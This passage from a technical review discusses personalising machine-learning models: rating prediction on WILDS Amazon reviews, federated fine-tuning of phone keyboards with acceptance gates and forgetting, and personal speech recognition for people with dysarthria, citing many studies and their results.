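Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) come closest to this comparison for the Amazon reviewers in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They gathered another 268,761 reviews by the 1,334 test reviewers, about 200 each, and trained a shared model with the true ratings of these reviews. They also tried four methods that use the same reviews without ratings. CORAL matches the features of training and test reviews. DANN trains the features so that a second network can't distinguish training reviews from test reviews. Pseudo-labelling uses the model's predictions as labels. Masked-word training trains the model to fill in missing words in the new reviews before it learns to predict ratings.

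Zhu and colleagues instead kept one shared model and gave it 20 of the reviewer's other reviews, without ratings, alongside each review to be rated. They reasoned that a person's writing style holds clues to how that person uses the stars. They used a newer text model than DistilBERT because it accepts longer inputs. The table gives 10th-percentile accuracies in per cent, with the result of standard training from the same study.

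| Method | Data from each test reviewer | Standard training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | about 200 unrated reviews | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| DANN | about 200 unrated reviews | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-labelling | about 200 unrated reviews | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Masked-word training | about 200 unrated reviews | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| Shared model trained with true ratings | about 200 rated reviews | 54.2 | 56.4 |
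| Other reviews added to the input | 20 unrated reviews | 55.1 | 56.4 |

Training the shared model on 200 rated reviews from each test reviewer improved it by only 2.2 points, so unfamiliar vocabulary or products can't be the main problem. The remaining explanations are concept shift and ratings that the text doesn't support, and a shared text-only model can fix neither. Pseudo-labelling is especially unpromising under concept shift, because the model rates a harsh reviewer's text on the scale it learned from everyone and then trains on those ratings.

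Adding other reviews to the input raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 72.2% to 73.4%, and results varied by 0.8 points between training runs. That average is still above the 54.7% at the 10th percentile that Zhu and colleagues quote as the best on the benchmark's public leaderboard, from a method called LISA. On another dataset, where several people had judged the sentiment of each sentence, Zhu and colleagues added a profile of the person with twelve items such as age, income and politics, and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5%. Such a profile comes close to identifying someone, so the model may have learned the habits of particular people if they also appeared in its training data.

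All the Amazon results come from small language models. A current large model would probably get more out of the text, but it would face the same limit if it received only the text. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) reports that large models better predict how a user will rate other products when the prompt includes that user's past reviews.

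### What a reviewer's own ratings could add

None of the methods in the table trains a separate model on each reviewer's own ratings. *Seeing stars* mentions that a review site could get such ratings simply by requiring rated samples of a critic's work when it admits the critic.

A few ratings from each reviewer could help a lot if reviewers differ mainly in their scales. Suppose that the 100 reviewers repeatedly write "It does the job", and that each gives their usual rating four times in five and the other rating the rest of the time. The shared model always predicts three stars, while a personal model predicts whichever rating the reviewer has given more often so far.

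| Ratings from each reviewer | Average accuracy | 10th-percentile accuracy | Harmed reviewers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared model) | 56% | 20% | none |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 12 |
| 3 | 74% | 20% | 6 |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 3 |

The average accuracy can't exceed 80%, because no reviewer follows their own scale more than 80% of the time. The personal model harms reviewers who usually give three stars but whose first few ratings happened to be mostly fours. After three ratings, it still makes the wrong prediction for just over ten reviewers in 100, so the 10th percentile doesn't move. After five ratings, it is wrong for about six in 100 and the 10th percentile jumps to 80%, although three reviewers are still much worse off than with the shared model.

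## Phone keyboards and the users made worse off

Every message a user types gives a phone keyboard that suggests the next word more training examples, without anyone having to label them. The input is the text so far, and the label is the word the user types next. Developers can therefore test personal fine-tuning on very many people at once.

Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, fine-tuned a model on individual users' data on hundreds of thousands of phones running Google's keyboard. The base model was a recurrent network, which reads words in order and keeps a running summary of them. It had 1.4 million weights, very few by current standards, and could suggest only words from a fixed list of about 10,000. Google had trained it by federated learning on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones.

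Each phone in the experiment sorted its stored text by date. It measured the base model's accuracy on the newest 20%, fine-tuned a copy on the oldest 80%, and then measured the copy on the same 20%. Training stopped after one pass through the training text or about 5,000 words, whichever came first. The phone sent the accuracy results to Google, but the text stayed on the phone. Users noticed nothing, because their keyboards kept using the base model. Splitting the text by date is more realistic than splitting it at random, since a personalised model has to predict what its user will type later.

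With the best settings, mean accuracy rose from 0.166 to 0.19, or about 2.4 more correct predictions per 100 words. Accuracy rose by at least 0.02 for 47% of users, while the others gained less or lost accuracy.

The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and on the batch size, the number of examples in each step. The best combination was batches of 5 and a rate of 0.1. With the same batches and a rate of 1.0, mean accuracy fell by 0.019 and many users ended up with a worse model, probably because the steps overshot. With larger batches, a rate of 1.0 gave a slightly lower mean gain than 0.1 (0.015 against 0.018) and more large losses, but more users gained at least 0.02 (39% against 29%).

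Gains were larger for users with more stored text, up to a point, and for users for whom the base model had been least accurate. Part of the second pattern may be chance, because a base model that happened to score low on a user's test words leaves more room for an apparent improvement.

### Users who would do better alone

Some people's writing is so unusual that a shared model helps them little. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. They also trained a model from scratch for each user on that user's posts alone. For 7,377 users (9.2%), this individual model was more accurate than the shared one. These users tended to write short, simple and repetitive posts that resembled nobody else's. One example is "gucci gang gucci gang gucci gang", which a model can learn from very little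 data.

The share of users made worse off grew when the server protected the shared model with differential privacy or median aggregation. Differential privacy adds noise and limits the size of each user's update. Median aggregation sets each weight using the middle value of the users' updates instead of the average, so that a few malicious phones can't steer the result. Both methods also reduce the influence of honest users whose data is unusual.

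| How the server combines updates | Users better served by a model of their own | The same, after adapting the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Average with differential privacy | 21.2% | 1.9% |
| Median | 52.2% | 18.7% |

The last column shows that adapting the shared model to each user removed most of the disadvantage. Yu and colleagues tried four ways of adapting it, including tuning all the weights and tuning only the top layer. They appear to count the best of the four for each user, which overstates the benefit. Each user's test text was only 15 to 50 posts, so some of the comparisons were decided by chance.

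They also retrained the shared model without the 7,377 users. Its accuracy on those users' posts fell only from 20.3% to 20.1%, so taking part had barely improved its accuracy for them.

### How many users fine-tuning harms

Fine-tuning a shared model on a user's phone can make it less accurate for that user, even when the shared model was better than one trained on the user's data alone. In *Motley*, a benchmark for personalised federated learning, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) counted the users who lost accuracy after fine-tuning. They took people whose data had not been used to train the shared model, fine-tuned it on half of each person's examples and tested it on the other half.

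| Data | Task | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Harmed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Recognise a character | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
| Stack Overflow posts | Predict the next word | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
| Photographs of landmarks | Recognise the landmark | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| TED talks in English and Spanish | Predict the next word | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |

The 40% figure for TED talks is weak evidence of real harm. The average gain was only 0.2 points, and if fine-tuning only changed a few predictions at random, close to half of the users would score lower by chance. The Stack Overflow figure is more informative for keyboards, because fine-tuning clearly helped there on average and one user in seven still scored lower. That share is well below the 44% calculated earlier for an app whose users differ in only one way.

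Part of the harm comes from fine-tuning on too little data. The users who lost accuracy tended to have few examples, and when Wu and colleagues cut every user's fine-tuning set to a half and then a quarter, average accuracy after fine-tuning dropped quickly. Some of the measured harm is only noise from small test sets. When they tested the same fine-tuned models on the same users with fewer held-out examples, the gains and losses spread further apart.

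Everyone also got the same learning rate, number of passes through the data and choice of layers to tune, but settings that suit most people can be wrong for a few. Choosing settings for each user from their own data did worse on Stack Overflow, because a single user had too little data to choose them well. It helped in a study of brain scans, where nine participants had an average of 5,400 examples each. Fine-tuning harmed none of those nine, but it harmed 33% of 139 schools, which had an average of 111 examples each.

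The published shares of users made worse off also depend on how the researchers chose their settings. They picked the settings with the highest average accuracy, but found that other settings harmed fewer users. A developer who cared more about harm could choose those settings and accept a smaller average gain.

Giving each user the best of several shared models is a milder form of personalisation, and it still worked well when Wu and colleagues made the personal datasets smaller. But it gained much less than fine-tuning, reaching 57.3% on the landmark photographs compared with 77.3%, and in training nearly all users often ended up with the same model. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) reports a similar result on synthetic data with four groups of users who had different preferences. A separate model for each group was more accurate than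 a single shared model at first, but after about ten local updates the single model was more accurate for all four groups.

### Acceptance gates

In the *Motley* experiments, every user kept the fine-tuned model, even if it was worse. An acceptance gate is meant to prevent this. Wang and colleagues propose one and write that a phone could deploy a personalised model "if and only if it makes the user's experience better", but no test on a small held-out set can guarantee that.

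Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of words. A personalised model that is really 2 points better then fixes six words in 100 and spoils four. If a phone has stored 500 words, the newest 20% give the gate 100 words to test on. A gate that accepts any model with more correct predictions than the base model would reject about a third of these better models through bad luck. It would also accept about a fifth of the models that are really 2 points worse. With 5,000 stored words, and therefore 1,000 for testing, both error rates drop to between 2% and 3%. (This treats each word as independent. In real messages errors cluster, so the gate would need more text.)

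Wu and colleagues suggest accepting a model only if it wins by some margin, or fine-tuning only for users with enough data. If the gate in the example required a lead of at least five correct predictions in 100 words, it would accept only about 2% of the worse models but reject nearly four in five of the better ones. Waiting for more data avoids that trade-off, but new users get no benefit until they have enough.

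Paulik, Seigel and colleagues at Apple (2021) argue in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* that results are informative only when pooled from many devices, because those from one device are too uncertain. Apple therefore had phones try different settings for a personalisation method, and used the pooled results to choose one group of settings for everyone. In speech recognition, about 30 settings control how a phone turns sources such as the user's contacts and searches into extra vocabulary.

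Even pooled results needed a lot of data. Apple's estimate of the word error rate was 14.4% from 10,000 spoken requests, and settled near 13% only with 100,000 or more. Much of the noise arose because the phones had no correct transcripts, so a second model had to estimate how many words were wrong. Pooling finds settings that are good on average, but they can still be bad for a particular user.

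A gate matters more when the phone fine-tunes repeatedly. Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, simulated many rounds of training on a speech recogniser. When the phone accepted every new version without a test, the model could eventually drift far from its starting point. The gate should probably compare each version with both the base model and the previous version, since small losses could otherwise add up undetected.

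*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) warns that developers may never learn of such failures, because federated learning hides both the users' data and the outputs of their models. Google's experiment offers a partial solution, since each phone can report its accuracy before and after fine-tuning without sending any text. But measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which a keyboard gets from what the user types and a speech recogniser usually lacks.

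### What a personalised model forgets

A gate that tests only on the user's recent text can't detect what the model has lost elsewhere. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models for one to 15 passes over each user's data. With more passes, accuracy rose on the user's own held-out examples and fell on a random sample of other people's. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that recognise physical activities, with personalised models scoring above 0.8 on their own users' data but between 0.55 and 0.7 on data from everyone.

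A keyboard model that gets worse at predicting other people's text may not harm its user, because it only has to predict what that user types. The loss matters if the user's writing changes, for instance after a new job or a move abroad, and the model no longer predicts words the user now needs. The experiments probably overstate how much a typical user would lose, because they test on other people's text, and the user's future writing will presumably look more like their old messages than like a stranger's.

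Much of the forgetting is avoidable. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compared tuning all the weights from the start with tuning the last layer first and then all the weights. The table gives accuracies in per cent on each client's own data and on the other clients' data. (A client is one participant in federated learning, such as a phone or a hospital.)

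| Pictures | All weights, own data | All weights, others' data | Last layer first, own data | Last layer first, others' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from several sources | 91.2 | 67.9 | 91.2 | 82.8 |
| Objects in several styles | 64.9 | 42.5 | 68.5 | 57.5 |
| Corrupted pictures | 54.5 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 55.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 76.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |

Their explanation is that the shared last layer starts out badly matched to the client's labels. Training every weight at once puts some of the correction into the earlier layers, which distorts features that were useful for everyone. Fitting the last layer first leaves less error to correct in the earlier layers. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the features moved less when the last layer was trained first.

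Tuning the last layer first sometimes lowers accuracy on the client's own data. When the researchers created an artificial concept shift by swapping some of the labels differently for each client, the method kept accuracy on other clients' data much higher (72.3% against 56.2% at the strongest setting), but accuracy on the client's own data was one percentage point lower (90.9% against 91.9%).

A phone can also test for forgetting directly. *ValSub*, a method for personalised speech recognition, measures it on validation data that represent the base model's original training data. A gate could then require a good result on those data as well as on the user's. An accuracy test would still miss some changes. For example, a keyboard that started suggesting abusive text might still predict the next word well. Oh and Bui point to evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can undo some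 of a language model's safety training.

### Personal sets of about twenty examples

Recent work on federated fine-tuning of pretrained language models includes a warning about very small personal datasets. In *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), Naseer, Azhar and colleagues divided 20,000 labelled texts unevenly among ten simulated clients. The smallest client typically had about twenty training examples and the largest had several thousand. The clients trained LoRA adapters for language models with 110 to 125 million weights. In one version, all the clients shared the resulting adapter. In another, a method called Ditto gave each client a personal model and penalised it for moving away from the shared one.

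On all three datasets, personalisation lowered the worst-served client's score by between 0.4 and 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the shared model. Ditto closed at most 12% of the gap between training alone and sharing one model. Making its penalty a hundred times stronger hardly changed this, although a strong enough penalty would eventually reproduce the shared model.

How bad this is depends on what the client needs. Naseer and colleagues tested each client's model on texts from everyone, and scored it on the classes that the client held. If all of a client's texts belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is perfect on the client's own data but scores badly on this measure, because it predicts the same class for everyone else's texts. That would be a serious fault for a small hospital whose next patient may have a condition missing from its records, but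 it would matter less to someone who always writes about the same things.

Compared with each client training alone, Ditto did better on one dataset, worse on another and no differently on the third when tested on the clients' own held-out texts. A client with twenty training examples had only two or three for testing, so those results could hardly have been stable. An acceptance gate would have relied on the same two or three examples.

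Users with longer histories fare better. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes personal adapters for a language model with three billion weights, about 2,000 times as many as Google's 2019 keyboard model. A phone trained a separate adapter for each of 100 users to predict how they would tag films, taking a median of three minutes per user. Each user had between 21 and 774 past records, with a median of 36. The adapters improved performance by 12.0 points across all the test questions pooled together, but by only 2.7 points when every user counted equally. Users with long histories presumably supplied most of the questions, so the pooled figure mainly reflects their larger gains.

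### What keyboards do now

The main language models in Google's keyboard, Gboard, are shared across users. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model in production that learns from user data does so through federated learning with differential privacy. In the Reddit experiment, that kind of protection more than doubled the share of users who would have done better alone. Google's method is newer and draws on far more people, so the harm to unusual users may well be smaller, but the published averages don't show whether it is.

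The shared models have also improved. Google now uses large language models to write imitation phone conversations, and trains its small keyboard models on these before they learn from real users. Models trained on the imitation text initially had next-word accuracy 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on ordinary web text, but the advantage was slight once they had learned from real users. A better base model leaves less for personal fine-tuning to correct, so the gains Google measured in 2019 may not apply to its current keyboard.

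Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* lists a setting called "Personalize for you", which improves voice and typing recognition for one user. It keeps the data on the phone, and the user can delete them at any time. A separate setting, "Improve for everyone", covers federated learning. Google doesn't explain on the page whether "Personalize for you" fine-tunes a model's weights or uses a simpler method, such as remembering words.

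Remembering words solves a problem that fine-tuning the 2019 model could not. That model chose from a fixed list, so training could not make it suggest a pet's name that wasn't on the list. Grammarly's iPhone keyboard learns such words entirely on the phone. Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* describes how Google also looks for new words across many phones, using differential privacy, which is designed to hide anything that only one person types. A private nickname therefore has to be learned on the user's own phone. A word list is also easier to correct than a set of weights, because the user can remove the word.

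Research keyboards now apply the same idea to whole phrases. In *HUOZIIME*, Shan, Xu and Che (2026) built a keyboard that runs a language model on the phone and keeps a memory of what the user has typed. The model uses this memory when it writes suggestions, so the personal information is stored outside its weights.

If a keyboard stores a personal adapter, that adapter may not work after the manufacturer replaces the base model, because it was trained for the old weights. *Heirloom* (2026) proposes carrying the personalisation over by running the old personal model on its training inputs, on the phone, and training a new adapter to give the same answers. These answers often match the user's original labels, but where they don't, the new adapter learns the old one's mistakes. A user made worse off by the first adapter could therefore stay worse off after the upgrade.

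## Speech recognition for people with impaired speech

Personal fine-tuning gave Google's keyboard about two more correct words in every hundred. It can help someone with impaired speech far more, because the base model performs much worse for them. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech*, Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues (2021) tested a Google recogniser trained on typical speech. Its median word error rate was 23% for speakers with a mild impairment, 41% for those with a moderate one and 80% for those with a severe one. But labels are harder to get than for a keyboard, which collects them as its user types. People with impaired speech have to read sentences aloud, often with a condition that makes speaking tiring.

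Dysarthria can affect breathing, the voice, articulation, resonance and rhythm (*Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, 2025), and the effects vary by disease. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet, flat and breathy. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys muscle control, tends to make speech slow, nasal and imprecise. Such speech is rare in training recordings, so the base model has learned from few examples of it.

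People with the same diagnosis can also sound very different. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build the best recogniser for impaired speech. Its recordings come from the Speech Accessibility Project, a collection that the University of Illinois runs with five technology companies. The winning model's word error rate averaged 9.6% across speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points between speakers. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, a few of these speakers must have had very high error rates while most had low ones.

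Even people with identical clinical scores can need different models. Raja and colleagues used recordings of eight speakers whom clinicians rated in eight categories, including breathing, lips and tongue. Two of the women have the same rating in every category, yet Whisper got 43% of one woman's words wrong and 14% of the other's. Two of the men also share all their ratings. Whisper's word error rate was 99% for the first man. A model fine-tuned on the second man's speech reduced it to 75%, and a model fine-tuned on the first man's own speech reduced it to 43%. The two men's speech evidently has something in common, but more than half of the improvement required the first man's own recordings.

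### How many minutes it takes

The best data on how accuracy grows with recording time come from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of over a million recordings from more than 1,000 people with impaired speech. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek fine-tuned a model for each of 195 Euphonia speakers on random samples of 10, 50 or 250 of that person's phrases. They counted how many speakers' models reached a word error rate of 15% on home-automation commands such as "Turn on the radio". At that rate, Google's voice assistant carries out about 80% of such commands correctly.

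The base model reached the target for 35% of the speakers. Fine-tuning on 50 phrases from each speaker (three to four minutes of speech) raised the share to 63%, and 250 phrases (about 18 minutes) raised it to 79%. Using everything each person had recorded, a median of 2.1 hours, raised it to 90%. About half of the total gain came from the first 50 phrases.

The table gives the share of speakers who reached the target, by severity.

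| Impairment | Speakers | No phrases | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

The overall shares calculated from these rows are 29% with no phrases and 66% with 50, which don't quite match the published 35% and 63%. Someone with a mild impairment can reasonably stop recording after 50 phrases, while someone with a severe one still benefits from hours of recording. One fewer severely impaired speaker reached the target with ten phrases than with none. That could be chance, though problems with so few phrases would also be expected in theory.

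Conversation is harder to recognize because the sentences are longer and can be about anything. Tobin and Tomanek set a target word error rate of at most 20% for it. The base model met this target for 29% of speakers, and fine-tuning on 250 phrases from each speaker raised the share to about 73%. They also recorded 15 speakers talking freely about a topic of their choice. Fine-tuning on 50 phrases each person had read aloud reduced the errors in their free speech by an average of 34%, and using 250 phrases reduced them by 45%.

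A target for word error rate is only a rough guide to how useful a recogniser will be. Zheng and colleagues give the example of two recognisers that transcribed "how do you spell exercise". One produced "how to spell exercise", which kept the meaning despite an error rate of 40%, while the other produced "how do you feel exercise", which lost the meaning with an error rate of only 20%.

### Studies of a single speaker

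Case studies can follow one person for much longer. The German speaker whom Huber and colleagues worked with went on to read aloud for 92 hours, at home and with long breaks. The word error rate on read sentences fell from 15.8% with 1.4 hours of training data to 10.7% with 22.5 hours and 9.7% with all 98.6 hours, which included sentences corrected in the phone app. Each doubling of the data removed about 9% of the remaining errors between 1.4 and 22.5 hours, and less than 5% after that.

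The extra hours made a bigger difference to everyday speech. On the corrected sentences from the app, the error rate fell from 38.0% to 16.1% with 22.5 hours of read speech and to 7.8% with all of it. The last figure may be too low, because the reference text for each sentence began as the app's own transcript, and any mistake the speaker overlooked would count as correct.

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, built a recogniser for his own speech. He wrote and read out 765 sentences in European Portuguese, which gave him 3 hours and 22 minutes of recordings, and used them to train LoRA adapters for two sizes of Whisper on a desktop computer. The word error rate fell from 49.2% to 17.0% for the medium model and from 30.4% to 12.4% for the large one.

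The test was stricter than most because Fernando Lobo, who hadn't seen the training sentences, wrote 100 new ones, and Condado recorded them on a different day. However, all the recordings came from a quiet office, and Condado and Lobo say the model does noticeably worse in noisy places.

Condado now uses the model in a phone app that reads his words out in a synthetic voice. The app sends the audio to his own computer, so no company receives his recordings. The reply takes 1.85 seconds on average over a local network. Some transcription errors, such as confusing "I scream" with "ice cream", disappear when the phone reads the text aloud because the phrases sound the same.

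In *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR*, Muller, Tóth and Roberts (2026) measured the first half-hour in more detail for a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. They started with a version of Whisper that had extra training on Hungarian and fine-tuned it with a close relative of LoRA.

| Minutes of his speech | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
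| Word error rate | 49.5% | 47.4% | 44.0% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 34.4% | 30.0% |

Fine-tuning on five minutes of his recordings gave about 41% of the improvement that 30 minutes gave. The improvement shows no sign of levelling off as recordings are added, which agrees with the Euphonia results for severe impairments. With 15 minutes of recordings, replacing some of the read sentences with stories he told made no clear difference.

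The choice of base model can matter more than the personal recordings. In *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice*, Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues (2026) adapted four sizes of Whisper to an Italian woman with a voice disorder, using 22 minutes of her speech. Personal adapters reduced the word error rate from 68.8% to 53.8% for the smallest model and from 12.2% to 10.4% for the largest of the four. Even without personal data, the largest model was more accurate than the personalised versions of the other three. For Condado, however, a personalised medium model made far fewer errors than the large model without his recordings. A developer should therefore try a better base model first, but it may not be enough for speech as unusual as his.

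These case studies don't show how often the method works, because they involve people who were willing and able to record their speech, and researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts.

### Training on other impaired speakers first

Because people with impaired speech share some speech patterns, a developer can fine-tune the base model on a group of them before fine-tuning it on the individual. Raja and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the individual alone. With group training first, 128 personal recordings gave an average word error rate of 36.43%, close to the 36.99% that 256 recordings gave without it. Group training therefore seemed to halve the number of recordings each person had to make.

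The evidence for this is thin. Judging from the published percentages, two of the eight speakers probably had test sets of only 36 and 28 words, and one word in the smaller set changes the overall average by almost half a percentage point. When Raja and colleagues used all the personal recordings, the two routes tied at 36.5%. Their other figure for the group route, 32.6%, uses the best of seven models for each speaker. If they chose the best model by its results on the test recordings, as seems likely, that figure is partly due to luck.

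The man with the clearest speech did worse with group training. Whisper's error rate for him was 7.1%, and fine-tuning the encoder on his own speech reduced it to 6.6%. When group training came before personal fine-tuning, his error rate averaged 9.1%. His test set seems to have had only 212 words, so the increase from 7.1% to 9.1% is about four words. The result still fits the walking example, in which the users whom the base model already serves well have the most to lose.

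Tomanek and colleagues tested group training on 100 Euphonia speakers. For each speaker, they trained a group model on speech from more than 1,000 other people and then fine-tuned it on 50 of the speaker's phrases. The median word error rate was 8.0%, compared with 8.8% without the group model. The advantage was much smaller with more personal data, which would make sense if the group model mainly learns things it could also learn from enough of the speaker's own recordings.

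Group training also leaves users with fewer words to correct while recording. Tomanek and colleagues designed a method for phones that takes ten rounds. In each round, the user says five phrases, corrects the transcripts and waits while the phone trains the model. Over the 50 phrases, the median error rate in the transcripts was 15% when the phone started from the group model and 26% when it started from the base model. A deaf speaker who tried the method on a real phone finished in under an hour, and transcript accuracy rose from 48% to 63%.

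These results also show how much of the gain comes from personalization. The table gives the median word error rate for each group of speakers in the simulated phone training.

| Impairment | Base model | Group model | Group model plus 50 personal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23.2% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Moderate | 41.3% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Severe | 80.4% | 37.5% | 19.0% |
| All | 33.6% | 15.4% | 9.7% |

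About three quarters of the overall reduction in errors came from training on other people's speech. But the personal phrases halved the remaining errors for severely impaired speakers, and often made an unusable assistant usable. Of 20 speakers, none could get 80% of their home-automation commands understood with the base model, two could with the group model, and 12 could with a personal model.

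Studies that compare a personal model only with the base model can't separate the improvement that comes from learning one person's speech from the improvement that comes from learning what everyone's recordings have in common. Katkov and Liotta (2026), in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, separated the two for typical speech by also training one adapter on everyone's recordings. On parliamentary speeches, this shared adapter reduced a small Whisper model's error rate from 11.1% to 8.7%, while adapters for individual speakers reduced it only to 10.4%. The shared adapter had more data, and much of what the adapters had to learn, such as the style of the transcripts, was the same for every speaker. In Tomanek and colleagues' experiments, however, the personal models did better than the group model.

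Training on a narrow group of speakers can make recognition worse. Muller and colleagues trained Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser built around a language model, on short commands spoken by 47 Hungarians with Parkinson's disease. They measured its character error rate, which counts errors in letters instead of words. At the worst point in training, the rate had risen from 44% to 72% for their stroke patient and from 7% to 30% for ordinary Hungarian. Training on a larger mixture of mostly healthy Hungarian speech also made Qwen3-ASR worse for him, but it made Whisper slightly better. The Euphonia group probably helped because it was much broader, with over 1,000 people and many different conditions.

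Where no suitable group of speakers exists, a developer can try to simulate their speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for a Czech speaker who has severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe, and whom strangers can't understand. The researchers trained Whisper first on standard Czech, then on Czech altered to sound like speech from someone with such an opening, and finally on the speaker's own recordings, from a 33-hour collection. They report that the recogniser is helpful, and the speaker's feedback supports this.

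### Encoder or decoder, all weights or an adapter

Whisper's encoder passes its output to a decoder, which writes out the words. Researchers disagree about which of the two to tune. The table gives word error rates in per cent from three studies that tried more than one option.

| Speaker and model | What they trained | Base model | Decoder only | Encoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight English speakers, small | All weights | 70.9 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
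| Italian speaker, smallest | LoRA | 68.8 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 53.8 |
| Italian speaker, small | LoRA | 23.2 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| Italian speaker, medium | LoRA | 12.2 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| Hungarian speaker, large | LoRA | 49.5 | 44.8 | not tried | 29.5 |
| Hungarian speaker, large | All weights | 49.5 | 49.7 | not tried | 27.6 |

Tuning only the decoder was the worst choice in every row, and sometimes worse than not tuning at all. One would expect this under an input shift.

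Raja and colleagues found that adapting only the encoder was enough, but Giaimis and colleagues got clearly better results from adapting both the encoder and the decoder. A likely reason is that Raja and colleagues could change every weight in the encoder, while Giaimis and colleagues added small adapters to only some of its matrices. If the adapted encoder still gets some sounds wrong, an adapted decoder can learn to interpret its output. However, Giaimis and colleagues studied one speaker and did no significance tests, so the small differences for the medium model may be due to chance.

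Studies also disagree about how well LoRA works. Huber and colleagues found it clearly worse than tuning all the weights. Muller and colleagues at first found the same, with a character error rate of 13.9% for LoRA and 11.4% for full tuning. Their first adapters changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different moments in the recording. When they also adapted the feed-forward layers, which process each moment separately, the rate fell to 12.1%, and the word error rate was as good as with full tuning. The adapter took up 115 MB, compared with 3.1 GB for a full copy of the model. Part of LoRA's disadvantage may therefore come from which layers developers adapt.

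How much the model must change to suit a speaker also matters. *Residual Adapters for Parameter-Efficient ASR Adaptation to Atypical and Accented Speech* (2021) compares full tuning with another kind of small adapter. The adapters tended to lose slightly more accuracy for the speakers whom full tuning helped most, though the correlation was weak (0.34 for one type of recogniser and 0.19 for another). For a single user with a very unusual voice, a few per cent fewer errors justifies using 3 GB of storage. A company with thousands of users would probably choose adapters.

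Neither choice is safe without a test. Muller and colleagues used the same kind of LoRA training on two other recognisers that already handled Hungarian. The character error rate rose from 51% to 69% for one and reached 191% for the other, which got stuck repeating the same words. They hadn't adjusted the training settings for either model, so better settings might have worked. An acceptance gate would have rejected both fine-tuned models, even with a very small held-out set.

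### One model for all impaired speakers

If a shared model understood impaired speech from the start, people wouldn't have to record training data of their own. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added about 1,000 hours of Euphonia recordings to the roughly 100,000 hours of labelled speech used to train a large Google recogniser. For speakers who weren't in the training data, the word error rate fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for mild impairments, from 29.5% to 19.6% for moderate ones and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones. Accuracy on typical speech stayed the same.

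Tobin and colleagues compared the shared model with personal models on a smaller set of recordings. The large recogniser's error rate was 28.8% before training on the Euphonia recordings and 17.5% after, while the personal models' was 11.3%. Training on the recordings therefore closed 64% of the gap between the original recogniser and the personal models. The personal models used a much smaller and older network, with about 140 million weights against two billion. Tobin and colleagues didn't fine-tune the new shared model for each speaker, so the gap between shared and personal models could be wider than it looks. They conclude that a shared model may be enough for many people with milder impairments, but that those with severe ones may still be better off with a personal model.

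Error rates were even lower in the competition that Zheng and colleagues describe. The winning shared model got 8.1% of words wrong for speakers it hadn't been trained on, compared with 17.8% for an untuned Whisper. But nearly three quarters of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that most of the recordings are almost fully intelligible. The scoring was also lenient, because it capped the error rate at 100% per recording and compared each result with transcripts with and without stutters and false starts, keeping the better score. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a shared model would work for someone whose speech strangers can't follow.

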